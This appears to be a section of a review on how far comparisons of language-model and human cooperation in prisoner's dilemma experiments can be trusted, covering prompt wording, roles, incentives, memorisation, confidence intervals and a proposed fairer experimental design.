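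## How far the comparisons can be trusted

Language models cooperated at rates from 0 to 100 per cent in these experiments, while the people they were compared with cooperated at rates from 10 to 56 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Game played | K | Instruction to the model | Model rate | Human rate and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
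| Brookins and DeBacker | One-shot | – | – | GPT-3.5: 65% | 37%, average of earlier experiments |
| Polachek and colleagues | Three one-shot games in one conversation | 0.33 | Imagine being a Japanese student | GPT-4: 0–8%; GPT-3.5: 51–59% | 45%, Japanese students |
| Mei and colleagues | First of five rounds | 0.14 | Be a helpful assistant | GPT-4: 92%; GPT-3.5: 77% | 45%, classroom players |
| Zheng and colleagues | One-round matches with changing partners | 0.33 | Play a student whose points are worth money | Six models: 0–38% | 10%, laboratory participants |
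| Dvorak and colleagues | One-shot | 0.29 | Pretend to be a person | ChatGPT: 100% | 56%, online participants |
| Gao and Raffo | 100 rounds with changing partners | 0.50 | Maximise own points | Four of five models: 50–100% | 28.5%, laboratory participants |
| Cera Palatsi and colleagues | One-shot | 0.33–0.71 | Own prize depends only on own points | Llama: roughly 11–47% | 29%, festival visitors |
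| Affonso | All rounds of ten-round games | 0.40 in the standard version | No aim | 25 models: 1.5–71.5% | 37%, average of earlier experiments |
| Li and Shirado | One choice, with later rounds left uncertain | 0.33 | No aim | Ten models or settings: 0–100% | No human players |
| Kundu and colleagues | One-shot | 0.33 | Maximise own points | About 0%, except GPT-4o | No human players |

Of the eight comparisons with people, only the one by Dvorak and colleagues used human and model choices from the same experiment. The other seven compared new model answers with older human data.

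### GPT-4 at 92 per cent and at 8

The results conflict most for GPT-4, which cooperated 92 per cent of the time in Push and Pull, the classroom game, but between 0 and 9 per cent of the time in the Japanese students' game, depending on the stake and the wording. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two experiments differed in at least seven ways.

| Difference | Push and Pull | Japanese students' game | Tested separately on GPT-4? |
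|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Five with one partner | One with each partner | No |
| Wording | Push money to a partner or pull it to oneself | Send or keep money, or choose Strategy A or B | Partly: the second wording cut cooperation from 8% to 0% |
| K | 0.14 | 0.33 | No |
| Role | Helpful assistant | Japanese college student | Only in other games |
| Form of answer | Text from which the researchers extracted a choice | One letter, with no explanation | Only in other games |
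| Place in the conversation | First decision | Average of three games | Yes: cooperation was highest in the first game |
| Version | Snapshot of 14 March 2023 | "ChatGPT-4.0" | No |

A game's place in the conversation explains only a small part of the gap. Under the first wording, GPT-4 gave 95 cooperative answers out of 1,157. Even if all 95 came from first games, which made up about a third of the total, its rate in those games would have been about 25 per cent. The difference in K makes the gap harder to explain.

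Assigned roles can change GPT-4's choices. Mei and colleagues gave it different occupations in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. GPT-4 would usually accept as little as $1 as a mathematician but usually demanded $50 as a legislator. Nobody has replaced the helpful assistant role with the Japanese student role in either prisoner's dilemma, so the size of that effect is unknown.

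The number of rounds is the difference that most needs a direct test. GPT-4 can cooperate without the prospect of later rounds, since it made the cooperative first move 88 per cent of the time in the one-shot sequential game described earlier. But that game's wording and payoffs differed from those of Push and Pull, so the result does not show what GPT-4 would do in a single round of Push and Pull.

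It may be impossible to tell which version was tested, because "ChatGPT-4.0" could refer to any of several snapshots. Mei and colleagues warn that snapshots of the same chatbot can answer the same question differently, and recommend naming the exact one.

### Five stories with the same payoffs

Changing the story can move GPT-4 from one extreme of cooperation to the other, even in a one-shot game. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 the same payoffs in five stories. They ran each model 300 times per story, at a temperature of 0.8. The payoffs were 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, which give a K of 0.25.

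Apart from GPT-4's 100 per cent, Lorè and Heydari show the rates by story only in charts, but they describe the pattern in words.

| Story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends seeking a compromise | Mostly defects, but less than in most stories | Cooperates 100% of the time | Cooperates most |
| Two company heads setting environmental policy | Mostly defects | Mostly defects, but less than in the three stories below | Cooperates second most |
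| Diplomats at a summit | Mostly defects, but less than in most stories | Mostly defects | Defects more |
| Colleagues competing for promotion | Mostly defects | Mostly defects | Defects more |
| Heads of two firms at a business meeting | Mostly defects | Mostly defects | Defects more |

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its choice in the friends story, it said the lack of a second meeting was a reason to cooperate, because the friends would have no chance to make up for a bad choice. A selfish player would instead see it as a reason to defect.

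However, the stories changed the players' goals as well as the setting. In the full prompts, which appear in the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), the business player's goal is to make the largest profit for the firm. The friend's goal is to choose what is best for the friendship and fits the friend's own values, with points as the stated measure. Later in the prompt, every player is also instructed to get the highest possible score. So a friend who defects on a cooperator earns 10 points for supposedly helping the friendship. GPT-4 may have resolved this contradiction by following the story and ignoring the points.

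The payoffs also fail the condition 2R > T + S, so a player who wanted the highest combined payoff and expected the other to cooperate would defect.

GPT-3.5's results show why a single game can mislead. Lorè and Heydari also tested Prisoner's Delight, a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, and GPT-3.5 still mostly defected. In one explanation, it wrote that defecting was better because 2 points was more than 3. Its defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore poor evidence of selfishness or strategic skill. GPT-4 always cooperated in Prisoner's Delight, so its choices depended at least partly on the payoffs.

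People also respond to wording, as the Community Game and Wall Street Game showed, so a model that responds to a story is not necessarily unlike people. It is harder to say whether models respond more strongly. GPT-4's cooperation rate changed much more between stories than the difference of about 30 percentage points found in people, but the human experiment changed only the game's name. Lorè and Heydari know of no exact human counterpart to their five stories, and people might also cooperate almost every time with a friend.

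Affonso's comparison of 25 models is the largest, but its ranking of them could change if the game were presented with a different story. Affonso registered tests with cover stories, different goals and different personalities for these models, but did not run them at scale.

### Points as a goal and points as money

Experimenters usually tell people how they will be paid and let them decide what they want. Several teams instead tell models to maximise their own points. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, adding one sentence with this instruction made three cooperative models defect almost constantly.

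A similar experiment with a different game suggests that such instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard play a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. The first player could send up to 12 points, which the researchers tripled, and the second could return some of them. Each chatbot played with a prompt that called it selfish, one that called it unselfish and one that gave it no character. These descriptions changed the amounts sent and returned more than switching between chatbots or versions of the game did. When called selfish, all three chatbots sent and returned less than people did.

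Telling models to maximise points can be justified, because money gives people a reason to want a higher score and a model with no stated aim has no such reason. But with that instruction, the game tests a model's ability to find the dominant action more than its inclination to cooperate.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that models given no aim often treated the games as contests and defected to beat the other player, even in games where this made both worse off. To prevent this, the researchers tied each player's prize to that player's own points. The prompt then explains how the payoffs work without telling the model to care only about its own, which is closer to the instructions people usually get.

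The payoffs are imaginary for a model. Comparisons between paid and unpaid human experiments offer some reassurance, because they found no clear difference in cooperation, but the estimates were imprecise. The imaginary sums can also be far larger than anything a human participant could win. Cera Palatsi and colleagues told the models that each point was worth 10 euros, so mutual cooperation paid each player 100 euros, while the festival visitors earned lottery tickets.

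Experimenters can at least make a model's choice cost somebody real money, as Dvorak and colleagues did when they had ChatGPT decide on behalf of a participant. Ou and colleagues also cite a 2024 trust-game experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which language models responded to actual incentives. The simpler solution is to have some people play for imaginary points too.

### A game that every model has read about

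The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recall what players are supposed to do instead of working it out. In the explanations that Lorè and Heydari collected, GPT-4 often mistook other two-player games for prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these games, where mutual cooperation was the best outcome for both players, it made this mistake but still cooperated. Identifying a game as a prisoner's dilemma, correctly or not, therefore does not determine which action a model will choose.

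Teo argues that models retrieve the solutions to famous games, and expects them to make distinctive mistakes in unfamiliar ones. One check Teo proposes is whether a model's choices stay the same when the game is paraphrased. GPT-4's cooperation in the friends story fits this view poorly, because that story used the textbook letters C and D for the two actions.

Researchers have tried three ways of separating recall from reasoning, and each has limits.

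One approach is to disguise the vocabulary. Qwen still played close to the textbook solution when Cera Palatsi and colleagues avoided game-theory terms. They suggest that it may have been trained on more game theory or may simply reason better, but changing the wording doesn't show which explanation is right. Renaming the actions Circle and Square made even the most cooperative models erratic. This suggests that they had been responding to the word "Cooperate", but the unfamiliar labels may also have made the payoffs harder to follow.

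Another way to test for memorisation is to use payoffs that no human experiment has used. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 such games, and argue that it could not have memorised human results that do not exist. This rules out copying the answer to a particular game, but Llama could still have recognised a prisoner's dilemma from the order of its payoffs, which is the same whether T is 15 or 20. The researchers also point out that three models trained on similar text played very differently, which counts against simple recall of the same published results.

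A third way to test whether a model recognizes the game is to ask it. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) examines a different kind of game, in which players try to coordinate. Its checks include whether the model identified the game as one of coordination and whether it predicted that play would settle on a single outcome. A model that can do both may be reproducing a result from its training data. Experimenters could ask a model similar questions about the prisoner's dilemma after recording its choice.

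Changing the setting completely would disguise the game better. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe how an earlier team did this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give another person electric shocks. The team wrote a new scenario about sleepiness and driving so that a model could not repeat the famous result. An early GPT model obeyed 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent of people in Milgram's experiment. No comparison in the table at the start of this section disguises the prisoner's dilemma as thoroughly and also tests people on the disguised version.

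How much a model's familiarity with the game matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know how a model will act can treat what it learned about the game in training as part of the model. Many human players have also seen the game before, including some students who play it in economics classes. But someone using a model in place of people in new situations needs it to do more than reproduce what it learned about familiar ones.

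### Who the other player is

The prompts also describe the co-player differently. In the Japanese students' game, the co-player is another participant whom the player will never meet. In Push and Pull, it is another player, and in the five stories, a counterpart with a job or a friendship. Gao and Raffo's models apparently played copies of themselves.

Small details about a co-player can change a model's choice. GPT-4 demanded more on average in the ultimatum game when Mei and colleagues told it the proposer's gender, whichever gender they named. One of the five stories, the business prompt, gives a less obvious cue by stating that both players have the same motives, which might lead a model to expect the same choice from both. Signals that the players are alike moved several newer models from always defecting to always cooperating.

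The human rate also depends on the co-player, but in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues it was only seven percentage points lower with ChatGPT than with a person. Most of the gaps between models and people are much larger. Leaving the co-player unspecified therefore matters little for the human benchmark, but it could matter a lot for the model's rate. Experimenters can deal with this by describing the co-player to models and people in the same words.

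### What a zero in ten calls means

Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each model, and most models defected every time. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed cooperation rate and n is the number of answers. When p is zero, this formula gives a margin of zero, even though ten answers are too few to show that a model never cooperates.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from the true rate instead. For an observed rate of zero, the condition is

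p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84)

A model that defects ten times out of ten could have a true cooperation rate of up to about 28 per cent (the upper limit is 3.84/13.84). That is only just below the 28.5 per cent cooperation rate of the people who changed partners in Brussels.

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in its 32 choices in matches that lasted exactly one round, which puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its cooperation rate at 10.7 per cent. People in that treatment cooperated 10.3 per cent of the time, so these 32 choices alone do not show that DeepSeek-R1 was less cooperative than people. With no cooperation in 100 choices, the limit would be 3.7 per cent.

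Repeating a prompt more times makes the estimate more precise for that prompt only. Under the first wording of the Japanese game, GPT-4 cooperated in 95 of 1,157 answers, which gives an interval of about 7 to 10 per cent if every answer is independent. Under the second wording, it cooperated in none of 1,189, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.3 per cent. The intervals do not overlap even though the payoffs were the same, so an estimate from one wording can be badly wrong for another.

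The same problem affects Affonso's intervals, which are based on the number of games each model played. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 71.5 per cent over 72 games, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 60 to 81 per cent. But repeating the games against the same fixed rules would not show how the average would change with a different list of rules.

### One model is not a crowd

Repeated calls sample one model, while human data sample many people, as Mei and colleagues point out about their own results.

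Choices made by the same person are not independent, so the margin of error should be based on the number of people. The 162 Japanese students made 4,860 choices and cooperated 45 per cent of the time on average. Treating each choice as independent would give a margin of error of only 1.4 percentage points. But the students' individual rates had a standard deviation of 33 points, so the margin based on students is 1.96 × 33/√162, or about 5 points.

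A model has no individuals to count, but if the aim is to know how it would play under other wordings of a game, the sample size is the number of wordings tested, not the number of answers. Suppose a researcher calls a model 100 times with each of ten wordings, and it always cooperates in five and always defects in the other five. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an interval of 47 to 53 per cent for the cooperation rate, while the Wilson interval for five wordings out of ten is 24 to 76 per cent. The example is extreme, but GPT-4 was almost as all-or-nothing in the games of Lorè and Heydari.

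Some descriptions of sample size can mislead. Phelps (2025) gave GPT-3.5 five roles, such as a ruthless trader and a selfless philanthropist, and counted the calls as equivalent to 450 human participants. The calls measure GPT-3.5's behaviour in those roles precisely, but they do not provide 450 different points of view. Ou and colleagues asked for 30 one-shot games in each query, so their 600 to 700 responses for each chatbot and character came from about 20 queries. Answers within one query can influence one another.

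One response to the complaint that models are too uniform is to vary the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation. MobLab's *Using large language models to categorize strategic situations* reports that this can reproduce the full range of human behaviour in classic games. But the researcher then has to decide how common each type of player should be. In an early simulation that Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe, the population that matched human choices had 52 per cent selfish agents, 32 per cent who wanted the highest total and 15 per cent who disliked inequality. Those shares came from the human data, so they can be evidence of the model's ability to predict people only if they also work in a game that wasn't used to choose them.

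### A fair comparison

A fairer experiment would give people and models the same game in the same month. The payoffs could be 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which many of the model studies have used and which keep K at 1/3. Every player would choose once, without learning the result. The instructions would explain the payoffs and say that there are no further rounds, without naming the game or telling anyone what to aim for.

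The researchers would write at least 20 versions of those instructions, some with neutral letters and others with everyday stories, and shuffle the letters and the order of the options. Fifty people would read each version, 1,000 in total, and each model would answer each version 50 times in separate conversations. Half the people would play for money and half for imaginary points. The unpaid half is the closer match for the models, and comparing the two halves would show how much payment affects cooperation, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Half of each group would read that the co-player is a person and the other half that it is a language model.

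To help explain the choices, experimenters could ask each player afterwards whether the game was familiar and what it was called. They could also give other people, and models in new conversations, a version in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. A model that defects in this version too, as GPT-3.5 does, has probably misread the payoffs or is favouring an option because of its label.

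The main result would be the model's cooperation rate minus the human rate for each version, averaged over all versions. If those differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 20 versions would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Calling the model 1,000 times per version instead of 50 would hardly reduce that margin, but using 100 versions with the same spread would cut it to about 8 points. It would therefore be better to spend money on more versions than on more calls per version.

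The researchers would also publish the dated model snapshot, the temperature, the reasoning setting and every prompt. They could then run the same prompts on each new version. The human sample would need replacing less often, because people's cooperation rates have changed far more slowly than those of successive models.
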